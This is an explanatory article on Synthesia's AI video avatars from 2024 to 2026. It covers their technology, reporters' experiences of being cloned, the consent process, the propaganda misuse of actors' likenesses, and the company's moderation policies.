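# Synthesia's Expressive Avatars of 2024 and the debate over hyperrealistic AI video

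## What Synthesia released in 2024 and how its avatars are made

In April 2024, the London software company Synthesia released Expressive Avatars, synthetic video likenesses of people that speak whatever script a customer types in. The main difference from the company's earlier avatars is that the face and voice follow the mood of the text, so an avatar smiles when reading a cheerful script and speaks more slowly when reading a sad one. In June 2024, the company announced Synthesia 2.0, a wider set of tools for businesses to write, edit, translate and play such videos.

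Shortly before the April launch, Synthesia made an avatar of Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review. In *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me that’s so good*, Heikkilä (2024) asked whether a person's consent is enough to make such video safe, and what happens when viewers can no longer tell it from real footage.

Any customer can use a stock avatar, which usually has the face of a paid actor. A personal avatar, which Synthesia also calls a custom avatar, belongs to one customer or employee and is made from that person's own recording. A deepfake is AI-generated video or audio of a person doing or saying something they never did or said. Synthesia's avatars fit that description, but the company prefers "synthetic media", a general term for AI-generated video, audio and images, because many people associate deepfakes with non-consensual sexual material and political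 disinformation. Alexandru Voica, its head of corporate affairs, told Heikkilä that synthetic media is the "more benign, productive version". Both can be made with the same technique, so the distinction depends on purpose and consent.

Hyperrealistic video is realistic enough that a viewer could take it for a recording. Video that falls slightly short of that often makes people uneasy, an effect usually called the uncanny valley. Synthesia presented its 2024 avatars as a way to avoid this effect.

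### From dubbing to avatars

Victor Riparbelli, now the chief executive, founded Synthesia in 2017 with Steffen Tjerrild and two professors, Matthias Niessner of the Technical University of Munich and Lourdes Agapito of University College London. Niessner had researched how to transfer expressions from one human face to another on screen. Riparbelli thought this research could let people make video without cameras, much as software had let him make music without expensive synthesizers.

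Synthesia's first products were dubbing and lip-synching tools, which altered a filmed speaker's mouth to fit speech in another language. The Batch's newsletter item *Deepfakes Go Corporate* mentions a public service announcement by the footballer David Beckham that Synthesia's system translated into nine languages. The entertainment industry wanted very high quality but only in small volumes. "The first three or four years just weren't a success," Riparbelli told the Fortune reporter Allie Garfinkle. *AI avatars are here in full force* (Garfinkle, 2025) recounts that the founders sent a cold email to the investor Mark Cuban, who committed $1 million after a twelve-hour exchange.

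The company changed direction in 2020. People working in training, marketing and customer support had told the founders that nobody read their documents and that filming was too slow and expensive to do often. For these customers, an avatar had to be better than a PDF, which is easier than being better than an actor. By the April 2024 launch, Synthesia counted 55,000 businesses as users, according to *AI start-up unveils avatars that convincingly show human emotions* (Davies, 2024). It offered about 225 stock avatars.

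Synthesia's first generation of avatars looked clunky. Heikkilä describes looped movements with little variation, and later versions that still stumbled on complicated words and ran slightly out of sync. Because the movements loop regardless of what the avatar is saying, a nod or a raised eyebrow often lands on the wrong word. Jonathan Starck, then the company's chief technology officer, pointed out that people have watched faces since infancy and notice at once when something is off.

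Rendering added to the trouble because Synthesia relied for much of it on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, one that generates images and one that tries to detect them, until the second can no longer tell real images from generated ones. GANs can produce sharp images, but the two networks easily fall out of balance. Heikkilä calls the process laborious and the technology unstable. Synthesia also had to combine the GANs with computer vision and conventional visual effects to get a finished video.

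### How EXPRESS-1 turns a script into a performance

EXPRESS-1 is the AI model behind Expressive Avatars, which Synthesia counts as its fourth generation of avatars. The following rough outline of the process is based on the company's launch post and what its staff told reporters.

1. The customer types a script and chooses an avatar and a voice.
2. A large language model, a neural network trained on great quantities of text, processes the script and infers its tone. Synthesia's name for this step is "automatic sentiment prediction", according to TNW's *AI unicorn Synthesia launches most ’emotionally expressive’ avatars on the market* (2024).
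3. The system generates speech in a matching tone.
4. EXPRESS-1 predicts facial expressions, blinks, gaze and head movements that fit the timing, intonation and emphasis of that speech.
5. A diffusion model generates the pixels. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains, with the speech and the predicted movement steering the result.

A diffusion model starts from noise, so different starting noise can lead to a different result. That would explain why customers who dislike one rendition can regenerate it to get another, a feature Synthesia (2024) advertised in its launch post. The movement no longer comes from a fixed loop, which is probably the biggest reason the 2024 avatars looked less stiff.

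The company filmed actors in its London and New York studios for training data. Heikkilä reports around 1,000 actors over the preceding year, while SmartPlanet's *These AI avatars now come with human-like expressions* reports "thousands", based on a demonstration by Riparbelli. SmartPlanet also reports that the language models were open source and that Synthesia used nothing scraped from the web to train EXPRESS-1 itself. Riparbelli said the company avoided AI-generated training footage because a model trained on synthetic speech learns to reproduce it. He thought the relatively small dataset was enough because the task is much narrower than that of a general video generator such as OpenAI's Sora.

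The company's demonstration used a three-line script: "I am happy. I am sad. I am frustrated." (SmartPlanet gives the second line as "I am upset".) The avatar spoke each line with a different face and tone. The demonstration shows the avatar's range well, but it is close to useless as a test of step 2 because each sentence names the emotion the avatar should show.

TNW's reviewer watched a fuller demonstration, in which the avatars smiled and were energetic for upbeat scripts, and spoke more slowly and with a sombre inflection for sad ones. The reviewer rated them the best AI actors so far, but said they slightly overdid their emotions, "closer to D-list soap stars than Academy Award winners", and moved only the head, face and shoulders.

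### Whether the avatars "understand"

In its launch post, Synthesia wrote that Expressive Avatars "don't just mimic human speech; they understand its context", and said they had a level of empathy previously found only in human actors.

The first claim could be true in a modest sense. A language model can often infer tone from context, even without emotional words. For example, a decent model will classify "We are closing the office in March" as bad news. If EXPRESS-1 receives that inference and renders a serious face, then part of the system has responded to the sentence's meaning.

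The company's own advice to customers suggests some caution about how reliably this happens. According to Synthesia's user guide, *Expressive Avatars*, the emotion "entirely relies on the script". Synthesia advises customers who want more emotion to add phrases such as "Fantastic!", use exclamation marks for excitement and ellipses for uncertainty, or type a smiling or frowning face in punctuation marks. An actor who understood the scene would need few of these surface cues and would know when to play against them. Heikkilä's avatar, by contrast, used a happy voice for a bitter line about tech companies "making a killing", in a script about non-consensual deepfakes. One line proves little about the average case, but it is the kind of error one would expect from a system that matches delivery to the local wording.

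"Follows the sentiment of the text" is a fair description of EXPRESS-1, and Synthesia uses that phrase too. Nothing the company has disclosed about the mechanism supports the word "empathy". In the launch post, Synthesia did not name the language models, give the size of EXPRESS-1, explain how the inferred tone reaches the model that moves the face, or report how often the tone suits the script. It called the prediction of movement "real-time" but did not say how long a finished video takes to generate.

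### Synthesia 2.0

The June 2024 announcement mixed working features with plans. VentureBeat reported at the time that some capabilities would arrive the next month and others over the following months. The table compares what Synthesia (2024) announced in June with the shipped features the company listed seven months later in its funding announcement, *Synthesia secures $180M in Series D funding to advance AI video* (Voica, 2025).

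| Feature | Position in June 2024 | Position in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studio-shot personal avatars | Enterprise customers could already book a studio session | Still on offer |
| Webcam or phone avatars with a natural background | An older version existed; the company announced better lip-sync and a cloned voice in over 30 languages | Out |
| AI Video Assistant, which drafts a video from a prompt, document or link | Working; brand fonts, colours and logos due in July, bulk conversion of help articles "soon" | Out; bulk conversion not on the list |
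| AI Screen Recorder, which transcribes a screen recording so that the user can edit it as text | Due "in the next few months" | Out, as a browser extension |
| Translations that update when the original changes | New that day, on top of an existing one-click translation into over 120 languages | Out |
| Video player that picks the viewer's language | Due in July | Out |
| Clickable hotspots, forms and quizzes in the player | Due later in 2024 | Still to come |
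| Full-body avatars that use their hands | Due later in 2024 | Not on the list |

Most of the ordinary software arrived roughly on time. Voica's announcement also described June 2024 as when the company had "begun the development" of Synthesia 2.0. In June itself, Synthesia had made the stronger claim that it was "introducing" the platform.

The two ambitious items were late. SiliconANGLE's *AI video platform Synthesia raises $180M, doubling valuation to $2.1B* (2025) lists the hotspots, forms and quizzes among the company's plans.

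The release of the full-body avatars is harder to date. In April 2024 Riparbelli told TNW that Synthesia's internal goal for the end of the year was an Apple-style keynote, with someone walking and talking, that looks entirely real. In June the company showed a clip of full-body avatars and promised that users would control them with reference images, videos and "skeleton sequences", which are moving stick figures that the avatar copies. SiliconANGLE reported that Synthesia already had a full-body avatar with moving arms and hands in 2024. But Voica's list from the same day as that article doesn't include one, and the company described full-body avatars as new when it released Express-2. SiliconANGLE may have meant the preview or a limited version. The better-supported date is September 2025, about eight months after the end of 2024, the year Synthesia had promised.

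### Express-2

Peter Hill, who became Synthesia's chief technology officer in January 2025, presented the new system, Express-2, on 4 September 2025. *Express-2 is Synthesia's next chapter for full-body, expressive AI avatars* (Hill, 2025) and a technical page on the company's research site describe it in much more detail than is available for EXPRESS-1. Express-2 consists of four models that work in sequence.

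**Express-Voice** turns the script into speech. It clones a voice from a sample recording, without retraining for each new speaker. The model has two stages, each with about 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The first stage is autoregressive, which means it generates codes for the sound one at a time, each based on the earlier ones. The second is non-autoregressive and can generate many codes at once. Hill reports a blind test, run by Synthesia itself, in which 100 native English speakers compared cloned voices in 17 accents and rated Express-Voice highest for matching the original speaker's identity, rhythm and accent. Synthesia's page about the voice model adds that the listeners could also hear the original recording, and that software scored how closely the clones matched the speaker and the emotion.

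**Express-Animate** generates gestures and facial motion from the audio, with no information about what the avatar looks like. Synthesia says on its research site that a single model for both motion and appearance would have needed far more data and computing power, and that training a model only on motion also produced richer gestures. Express-Animate generates several candidate performances for each piece of audio.

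**Express-Eval** scores the candidates. Its design follows CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Express-Eval converts a stretch of audio into a vector *a* (a list of numbers) and a stretch of motion into a vector *m*. Training on paired recordings moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, (*a* · *m*) / (|*a*| |*m*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The candidate with the highest score goes on to the last stage.

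**Express-Render** is a diffusion model that turns the chosen motion into video frames. It receives reference images of the person alongside the noisy frames, which keeps the face the same throughout the video. Synthesia claims that the model can generate 1080p video of any length at 30 frames a second without the face drifting. The full version was too slow for customers, so the company trained a faster copy that needs only two noise-removal steps. Even this copy took around eight minutes to generate one minute of video. Hill promised a quicker "Turbo" version.

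Synthesia gives sizes only for the voice model. It has not published parameter counts for the other three, in either of these accounts.

The design also bears on the question of understanding, because Express-Animate works "purely" from audio, in the company's description. The model may well pick up something from the words in the audio, but the gestures depend on how the voice sounds, not on a separate reading of the script's mood. Customers now control part of how the voice sounds. Hill suggests that they pick the "Excited" style for a marketing video and "Neutral" for customer support, which leaves some of the interpretation to the person making the video. They can also ask for more or less movement, change its intensity, switch camera angles, or change the random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) to get another take. Hill's list of controls does not include the skeleton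 sequences of June 2024.

Synthesia offered Express-2 first to paying customers and later on all plans. Synthesia's *Express-2 Avatars are here* lists five initial stock avatars, two of them available to free users.

### Express-3

Express-3 followed on 15 July 2026. Synthesia (2026) announced better lip-sync, more varied gestures that fit the script more closely, and videos that generate "up to 2x faster". *Meet Express-3, our most lifelike avatar yet*, a shorter notice from the company, also mentions sharper faces and far fewer problems with eye gaze, which implies that Express-2 had them. Performances shift between happy, serious, neutral and friendly according to the script, a narrower and more office-like range than the "massive spectrum of emotions" in the 2024 guide.

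The evidence for these improvements is thin. Synthesia evaluated the model through internal head-to-head comparisons of lip-sync, body motion, emotional control and "overall publishability". Neither announcement included scores or described the architecture, although Synthesia had described the architecture of Express-2. The claim that the model is "up to" twice as fast is a best case, and the company gave no generation time for it.

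With Express-3, customers can also create cartoon or mascot-like "Style Avatars" from a text prompt, without filming anyone. The corporate presenters of 2024 could only recite a script, but Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API* lets software developers put avatars that respond in real time, including Style Avatars running on Express-3, into their own web products. In October 2026 the company launched interactive avatars for coaching and interviews. In November it began to offer customers a real-time clone of themselves, which they make by chatting with a virtual interviewer and can share with anyone by link.

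Express-3 is replacing Express-2 in stages, beginning with stock avatars, but EXPRESS-1 remains in service. In a help article comparing stock avatars, Synthesia recommends the EXPRESS-1 ones for compliance training and leadership communications because they give "the most realistic and consistent output" of any type. This seems to conflict with the claim that Express-3 is the most lifelike avatar yet. Perhaps the older avatars make fewer errors because they move less, or perhaps the help article is out of date.

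## What reporters found when Synthesia copied them

The fullest account of being copied is Heikkilä's *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me* (2024). She went to Synthesia's East London studio in early April 2024, where Tosin Oshinyemi, the company's production lead, directed her much as he directs actors and customers.

### The studio session

A stylist checked Heikkilä's clothes, and a makeup artist touched up her face between takes so that she looked the same in every shot. She stood in front of a green screen and moved her head, and then her eyes, in a circle. As she understood it, this calibration let the system capture her natural colours and facial features. Next she said "All the boys ate a fish", a sentence that uses the mouth movements needed for vowels and consonants. The team also filmed her standing in silence, which they called "idling".

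Heikkilä then read one script in four moods: neutral and informative, encouraging, annoyed, and excited. The script was the opening of an invented YouTube show about handling criticism on a "spiritual journey". For the annoyed version, she imagined ranting to her partner. Oshinyemi told her she was definitely complaining and suggested adding some judgement next time. In some takes she could move her hands, and in others she held a metal pin between her fingers. Oshinyemi described this as a test of the "edges" of what the technology could do with hands.

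She recorded her voice separately by reading more text aloud, including a statement consenting to the cloning of her voice. David Barber, a machine learning professor at University College London who has no role at Synthesia, told her that natural-looking speech is difficult to produce because the eyebrows, facial muscles and shoulder shrugs have to be right as well as the mouth.

### What came back

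Voica emailed the videos the day after Heikkilä's final visit. "At first I thought the avatar was me," she wrote. As she watched more of them, she started to wonder whether she really squinted, blinked and moved her jaw that much. The avatar may have reproduced habits she had never noticed, or exaggerated them. She could not easily tell which, since most people find it strange to watch themselves on video.

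Heikkilä's partner, who was probably a better judge, called the animation "weirdly good" but was less impressed with the voice, which sometimes sounded exactly like her and sometimes "like a generic American". Heikkilä agreed, and added that she says "umm" and "ahh" more than her avatar did.

She was more generous about the accent. Her own is a mixture, from years in the UK, American television and an international school, and the avatar said "robot" sometimes in a British accent and sometimes in an American one. Heikkilä took this as a sign that the AI had picked up a real irregularity in her speech. That is possible, but a voice model that drifts towards a standard American accent when its predictions are uncertain would produce much the same result, and her partner's comment fits that explanation at least as well. A speaker with a steadier accent would have made a better test, because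 any drift would clearly be an error.

The avatar's emotional range was limited. It delivered Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech very matter-of-factly. Heikkilä wanted it to be furious while reading her story about non-consensual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, but it came out "complain-y and judgy".

Those two words closely match what she had recorded. None of her four readings was furious. The closest was the annoyed one, which Oshinyemi had praised as complaining, though he wanted it to be more judgemental. So the avatar may have lacked anger because Heikkilä never recorded any. But Synthesia had trained EXPRESS-1 on many professional actors, and one would expect the model to have learned something about anger from them. Filming the same person with and without an angry take would help show whether the missing recording was the cause.

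The avatar did best with ordinary material. An AI assistant condensed Heikkilä's long article about robotics into a short script, and she preferred the avatar's presentation of it to many corporate presentations she had sat through. She thought it might do for an end-of-year report to colleagues. Riparbelli has a similar use in mind: "What we're doing is more like PowerPoint than it is like Hollywood." Its flat delivery of Hamlet matters little for that purpose, though its limited range would be a bigger problem for a company announcing redundancies than for one explaining how to file expenses.

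### "Digital corpses"

Carl Öhman of Uppsala University, who studies the data people leave behind when they die, told Heikkilä that avatars like hers are "digital corpses". "It looks exactly like you, but no one's home," he said. He compared making one to cloning a person, finding that the clone is dead, and using electrical impulses to make the body move and talk.

Heikkilä wrote that this was "kind of how it feels", but her discomfort seems to have had a different source. She was put off by small details in which she did not recognise herself, and better animation could fix those. Öhman's objection would still apply, because even an avatar with perfect blinking and a perfect accent would have nobody behind it. The phrase "looks exactly like you" would describe that avatar even better.

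She concluded that Synthesia's technology and content moderation were significantly better than anything she had seen in the field, though imperfect. She also thought the experiment showed that the technology sector urgently needs stricter moderation and more robust ways to mark where content comes from, such as watermarks. She wrote that people might one day need safewords to prove they are human, "but that day is not today". She took some comfort from the avatar's cheerful delivery of a bitter line about tech companies, because she would never have said it that way.

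### Would it fool a stranger?

Riparbelli had told Heikkilä that the newest avatars could easily pass for real people. "I think we're 98% there," he said, without explaining what the percentage measured. In the article, Heikkilä judged that hers "could quite possibly fool anyone who doesn't know me very well". In a newsletter that month, MIT Technology Review's *My deepfake shows how valuable our data is*, she wrote more confidently that it could "easily" do so.

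The people who made these predictions about strangers already knew that the video was synthetic. Knowing this probably made Heikkilä a stricter viewer than most. She noticed the pronunciation of "robot" and thought that nobody else would. It also makes her verdict weak evidence of how often other people would be fooled. To find out, someone would have to show strangers real and synthetic clips of her without saying which were which.

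Her avatar was also made under favourable conditions. Synthesia chose the studio, directed the performance and made the avatar for a reporter who was going to write about the launch. An ordinary customer might get a worse result. With only one subject, it is also hard to tell which faults came from the technology and which from an unusual accent or an inexperienced actor. Later tests by reporters share most of these limits, although some avoid one or two.

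### Recording at a desk

Two months later, Heikkilä tried a simpler kind of personal avatar for MIT Technology Review's *Synthesia’s hyperrealistic deepfakes will soon have full bodies* (2024). It needed only a webcam-style recording. She recorded for ten minutes and had the avatar the next day, whereas the April version had taken hours in the studio and weeks of waiting.

The quicker avatar was less expressive. Its hands moved in loops, as Synthesia's first avatars had, while the April avatar did not use its hands to communicate. The company had therefore largely solved the problem for the face but still used a version of the old method for the hands. The same person tested both avatars, so differences between reporters' faces or voices cannot explain the loss of expression. But the recording method and the software both changed, so the comparison does not show how much the studio contributed.

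In July 2024 a reporter for GZERO Media (2024) made an avatar at the kitchen table. This also took ten minutes, and the avatar was ready a day later. The face and voice were nearly right, but the reporter found the result eerie to watch, which fits the uncanny valley quite well. Synthesia had said its new avatars would escape that effect. The reporter worked without Synthesia's lights, makeup artist or director, so the test suggests that Heikkilä's quick turnaround was not special treatment for a reporter and that a fairly close likeness did not require a studio.

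The voice was the weakest part of Heikkilä's studio avatar but the strongest part of another reporter's. In *I had a conversation with my AI twin*, the Tom's Guide reviewer thought Synthesia had copied his voice even more accurately than ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in synthetic speech. His ElevenLabs clone had fooled his children, but he ranked Synthesia's above it on his own judgement. He also found no competing product close to Synthesia's personal avatars in realism, though he thought one rival, Captions, was more flexible and worked better on a phone.

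By June 2025 the recording could be even shorter. Garfinkle read lines to a laptop camera for about two minutes and felt "about as socially awkward as I've ever felt while alone". Heikkilä, by contrast, had a director to tell her that she was doing well. Performing alone may limit how expressive people's recordings are, even when the software needs less footage.

### Two models, one face

Rhiannon Williams, also of MIT Technology Review, repeated the studio exercise in 2025 for *Synthesia's AI clones are more expressive than ever*. Synthesia made two avatars of her, one with EXPRESS-1 and one with Express-2. Comparing these two shows the effect of the model better than comparing Williams's avatar with Heikkilä's, because both have the same face and voice and come from the same recording session.

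The session took about an hour, and the avatars arrived a couple of weeks later. Williams's EXPRESS-1 avatar blinked far too much, and its body movements were out of sync with its speech. The Express-2 avatar looked much more like her, and its voice was very accurate. It gestured more than she does, but the gestures generally suited the words.

The avatar still had visible faults. The palms were unnaturally smooth, the hair hung stiffly when the body moved, and the eyes stared and seldom blinked. The intonation was sometimes wrong, with sudden bursts of enthusiasm.

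In 2024, Heikkilä wondered whether she really blinked as much as her avatar did. Williams's avatar from the same model also blinked too much, so EXPRESS-1 was probably the cause rather than Heikkilä's own habits, though two people are a small sample. Express-2 seems to have overcorrected for this.

Williams's result also seems to conflict with Synthesia's advice that EXPRESS-1 gives the most realistic and consistent output, but that advice concerns stock avatars and may not hold for personal ones.

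| Test | Recording | Wait | Main remaining flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heikkilä, April 2024, studio | Hours, with the voice recorded separately | Weeks | Unsteady accent, little emotional range |
| MIT Technology Review, June 2024, webcam-style | 10 minutes | Until the next day | Looped hands, less expression than the studio version |
| GZERO Media, July 2024, at home | 10 minutes | A day | Face and voice slightly off |
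| Williams, 2025, studio, Express-2 | About an hour | A couple of weeks | Smooth palms, stiff hair, staring eyes, odd intonation |

Copying a reporter took less time by the summer of 2024, mostly because the process had moved out of the studio. Williams still had to wait weeks a year later. The flaws are harder to rank because each reporter noticed different things and nobody scored the videos on a common scale.

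### An avatar that answers questions

All of these avatars read typed scripts, but in September 2026 a reporter for the technology news site TechCrunch tested one that holds a conversation. According to InternetUA's *У Нью-Йорку створили інтерактивний аватар журналіста* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the test, Synthesia photographed the reporter at its New York office and recorded about two minutes of speech. Over several days, the company made script-reading and interactive avatars, each with and without glasses.

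In the interactive version, one model converts the visitor's question into text, a language model writes an answer, a third model speaks it in the cloned voice, and a video model animates the reporter's picture to match. Synthesia has its own voice and video models, but customers can choose alternatives from companies such as Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs.

Photographs hold much less information about a person than Heikkilä's session did, because they don't show how someone blinks, squints or moves the jaw while talking. Unless Synthesia also has video of the person, the model has to fill in those movements from what it learned from other people. An avatar made this way could match every photograph of the reporter and still move like somebody else. Friends would probably notice this sooner than strangers.

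Heikkilä's avatar could get the tone of a sentence wrong, but it said only sentences she had approved. The bigger change is that an interactive avatar can give answers its subject has never seen, in the subject's own voice. Synthesia limited this risk by restricting the TechCrunch avatar to one of the reporter's articles, about why venture-backed startups commit fraud more often than other startups. When asked about the reporter's private life or earlier work, the avatar steered the conversation back to the article.

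InternetUA calls this a "deterministic" mode, meaning that the avatar is limited in what subjects it can discuss. In computing, the word usually means that the same input always gives the same output. The limit stops the avatar from making up details about the reporter's childhood, but it could still summarise the article incorrectly.

Synthesia had already given a similar job to a copy of its own spokesman, Voica. In August 2026 it introduced an "AI press officer" with his face and voice that answers questions about the company in real time (Synthesia, 2026). People could mistake that avatar's errors for official statements. A journalist's avatar could similarly misquote the journalist's own reporting, and the TechCrunch reporter came away thinking about digital doubles in a profession that depends on trust. The risk of misquotation is at least easier to measure than resemblance, because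 an outsider could ask the avatar a few hundred questions and check its answers against the article.

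## What consent covers and what it leaves out

Synthesia's policy is not to copy anyone without their explicit consent. At the studio in April 2024, Heikkilä read aloud a passage that allowed the company to clone her voice and to generate videos and speech with it from Voica's account. Customers who copy themselves at a desk record a similar statement on camera. For avatars made from a photo, Synthesia's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* requires the speaker to show they understand that the company will use their likeness to create an avatar and that the avatar can generate videos. The speaker must also read out a passcode.

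The passcode makes it hard to pass off old footage, such as a conference talk or a holiday video, as consent, because the speaker won't have read out the right code. Customers can upload existing footage for a video-based avatar, but according to Synthesia's *Create an Avatar* they must still record the consent live. Synthesia checks that the same person appears in the footage and the consent recording. It rejects recordings that show a screen or a replay, or a speaker who seems confused or coerced. It also refuses photos of celebrities and dead people.

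Some competitors have similar checks. D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar* also describes a spoken passcode and face recognition, but D-ID then saves the consent so the customer can reuse it for later avatars. HeyGen also asks for a live recording, according to *Recording your consent video*, but lets enterprise customers upload a video instead.

These checks work better against stolen footage than against a real-time fake, which could in principle read out the passcode too. Synthesia now sells real-time avatars itself, so the checks may need to become stricter as such tools spread.

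### Consent to the copy and consent to the script

The spoken consent statement covers the making of the avatar but not what it will say. This matters a good deal when someone other than the person depicted writes the script, but hardly at all for people who write their own.

Enterprise customers can request a colleague's avatar by emailing them a link. The colleague needs no Synthesia account, and the requester owns the avatar, according to Synthesia's *How do I complete a personal avatar request*. The requester can then write scripts for it that the colleague may never see. If the colleague opens an account with the same email address, Synthesia transfers the avatar to them and the requester loses access, which is a strong protection for colleagues who know about it. Synthesia promises "avatar owners" full control over how their avatars are used, but the requester is the owner until the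 transfer.

Moderators may notice someone who looks coerced on camera, but they are unlikely to spot an employee who agreed only because they did not want to refuse a manager. *AI human avatars* (Pavis and Lees, 2025), a University of Reading report on British businesses, lists the exploitation of workers among the risks of cloning.

Actors who become stock avatars give up more control, because any customer can write what their avatars say. Synthesia used to pay them each time a customer used their avatar, but Heikkilä reports that by April 2024 it had switched to a single up-front fee. The company could use an actor's avatar for three years, after which the actor could renew and return to the studio to make a new avatar, or decline and have the company delete the data.

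Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for 4,600 euros, or about 128 euros a month, according to an April 2025 AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. In 2022, he was sleeping at a friend's home. Someone in that position can give valid consent and still have little power to negotiate the terms.

### The Venezuelan newscast

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor who had appeared in Ridley Scott's *Prometheus*, signed a contract with Synthesia in 2021. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?* reports that he was worried about the scope of the agreement and contacted his agent, his union and lawyers. Synthesia responded with assurances about his avatar. Dewhirst later discovered that he had become the face of propaganda for Nicolás Maduro's government.

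Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported that Venezuelan state television broadcast propaganda videos from a fictitious news channel, House of News en Español. The videos showed an English-speaking avatar in what looked like a news studio.

A stricter consent check would not have prevented this. Dewhirst was who he claimed to be, had agreed to be copied, and had taken more advice than most people would, but he had no say over the script.

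Other governments' supporters used the same method. PetaPixel's *Venezuelan Government is Using Deepfaked Presenters to Spread Disinformation* (2023) describes fake American newsreaders in a pro-China campaign and videos in support of Burkina Faso's military rulers. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights and civil liberties, also documented misuse of Synthesia's avatars in 2023. In the Burkina Faso case, Synthesia said it had banned the user for breaking its terms but would not name the user. A ban stops the customer from making more videos but does not remove copies already in circulation, and an actor who does not know the customer's name can complain only to Synthesia.

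### Rules about what avatars may say

After these cases, Synthesia tightened its verification and moderation. It chose mainly to check scripts before generating a video, when it can still refuse, rather than try to remove videos that have already spread. In July 2024 Voica told GZERO Media, "We're not a marketplace of ideas," and said that the company banned hate speech and misinformation and allowed news content only from news organisations with an enterprise subscription.

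In October, Voica (2024) announced in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* that only enterprise customers with a custom avatar could make political content. Synthesia verifies the identity of enterprise customers, and a custom avatar shows the face of someone who belongs to the organisation behind the message. Anonymous customers could therefore no longer use an actor's face in a political video.

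House of News would probably have broken both rules. A genuine state broadcaster that passed the vetting and filmed its own presenter would be a harder case. Synthesia would then have to rely on its ban on misinformation, which requires somebody to judge whether the script is true.

That autumn Synthesia also took part in a red-team test, in which people deliberately try to get harmful content past a system's safeguards, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In November 2024 Martin Tschammer, Synthesia's head of security, announced that the company's moderation had withstood the test. This is the company's own account, so it is weaker evidence than a verdict from the testers would be. Claire Leibowicz of the non-profit Partnership on AI told Heikkilä that she was heartened by Synthesia's work on consent and moderation, but that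 no such process is flawless. Synthesia also acknowledges difficult borderline cases in its own case study, summarised in Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*.

By 2026 Synthesia was trying to block fewer legitimate videos. Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, wrote that the company had deliberately made its early filters strict and that they had produced false positives. Customers whose video failed moderation had previously risked losing the whole project, but could now edit the script and resubmit it. This is fairer to someone who made an honest mistake, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest customer to keep rewording a script until it passes, unless Synthesia watches for repeated attempts.

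The 2026 policies confirmed that, to protect the actors, stock avatars have stricter rules than custom ones. The table combines the October 2024 rule on politics with the guidance Diaz-Gomes gives Synthesia's customers in *Impersonation*.

| Script | Stock avatar | Custom avatar |
|---|---|---|
| A named employee introduces a topic | No | Yes, with that employee's avatar |
| Opinions or experiences that viewers could take for the actor's own | No | Restriction does not apply |
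| Satire, parody or tribute involving a public figure | No | Yes, if it does not mislead viewers |
| Political content | No | Enterprise customers only |
| A claim to be a specific real person, without disclosure | No | No |

Under Synthesia's rules, a stock avatar may not say "I've tried this myself and it really works", but may say that many users report good results. Actors' consent does not give them control over scripts, and such rules partly make up for this. However, Synthesia sets the rules, and actors do not approve individual scripts.

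Voica's 2026 post prohibits avatars that depict celebrities, public figures or dead people, yet Diaz-Gomes lists a historical recreation of a speech by Queen Elizabeth among acceptable scripts. The two are consistent if an avatar may speak her words without having her face.

The 2026 policies also cover custom avatars that a customer designs with AI without copying anyone. These need no one's consent, but the image model could still produce a face that closely resembles a real person's. Synthesia uses outside companies' models for this step, and Voica wrote that Synthesia now depends more than before on their checks to block non-consensual likenesses. The 2024 wording of the political rule limits political content to avatars based on a real user. An invented face would defeat the rule's purpose, since nobody is accountable for it, but the wording would exclude such faces if Synthesia still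 applies it as written.

### What actors are offered now

*Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, March 2025) gives the fullest recent account of the actors' terms. It confirms the flat fee and the three-year licence. Actors could opt out at any time, after which Synthesia would delete the avatar from its platform. The opt-out applies to new videos, so customers can presumably keep existing ones. Synthesia barred stock avatars from paid advertising on social media and required a separate release for broadcast.

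The company also set aside shares worth $1 million for selected actors whose avatars had been popular with customers or had appeared in its marketing. These actors receive options that vest monthly over up to four years. For them alone, this partly addresses the main drawback of a flat fee, which is that an actor earns the same whether customers make ten videos or ten million. Synthesia can now also generate stock avatars with AI, which will probably not help actors negotiate higher fees.

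For comparison, the actors' union Equity reached a deal for British film and television in November 2026 with Pact, the producers' trade body. Cedar News reported in *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) that the deal gives producers permission to use an actor's digital replica for a specific project, not "blanket consent". Creamer (2026) wrote in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* that almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer until 30 November.

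Synthesia's stock actors have nothing like a right to approve each project, and it is hard to see how a library open to every customer could offer one. They seem better off on deletion, because Synthesia promises to delete an avatar when its actor leaves, whereas Equity failed to obtain contractual safeguards for deleting replicas, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

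### Data that outlasts the agreement

If Synthesia has already trained a model on an actor's performance, deleting the avatar does not remove what the model learned. The company would have to retrain the model, but its published terms commit it only to deleting the avatar and the data. Synthesia told Heikkilä that it does not sell the data it collects but releases some for academic research. Complete deletion therefore also depends on any institution that has a copy.

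Synthesia now trains its models on more than the recordings of around 1,000 actors that Heikkilä described in 2024. PetaPixel's *Adobe Invests in AI Clone Startup Synthesia* (2025) reported that the company licensed video from the stock library Shutterstock in April 2025 for training. Contrary Research, an investor-run site, lists "publicly available content" as another source. It also reports that everyone whose likeness or voice Synthesia uses must give explicit consent, whether for stock or customer avatars. That rule protects people from being made into avatars without their consent, but it is less clear that people in stock clips agreed to have their footage used to teach a model how people move.

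In her follow-up for MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä asked what happens to such data in the long run. Öhman, the Uppsala researcher who called her avatar a digital corpse, told her that consent to data use presumes that both the person and the company will exist forever. When companies fail, their assets, including users' data, go to the highest bidder. He cited MySpace, whose data has changed hands several times since its collapse, and thought something similar might well happen to Synthesia.

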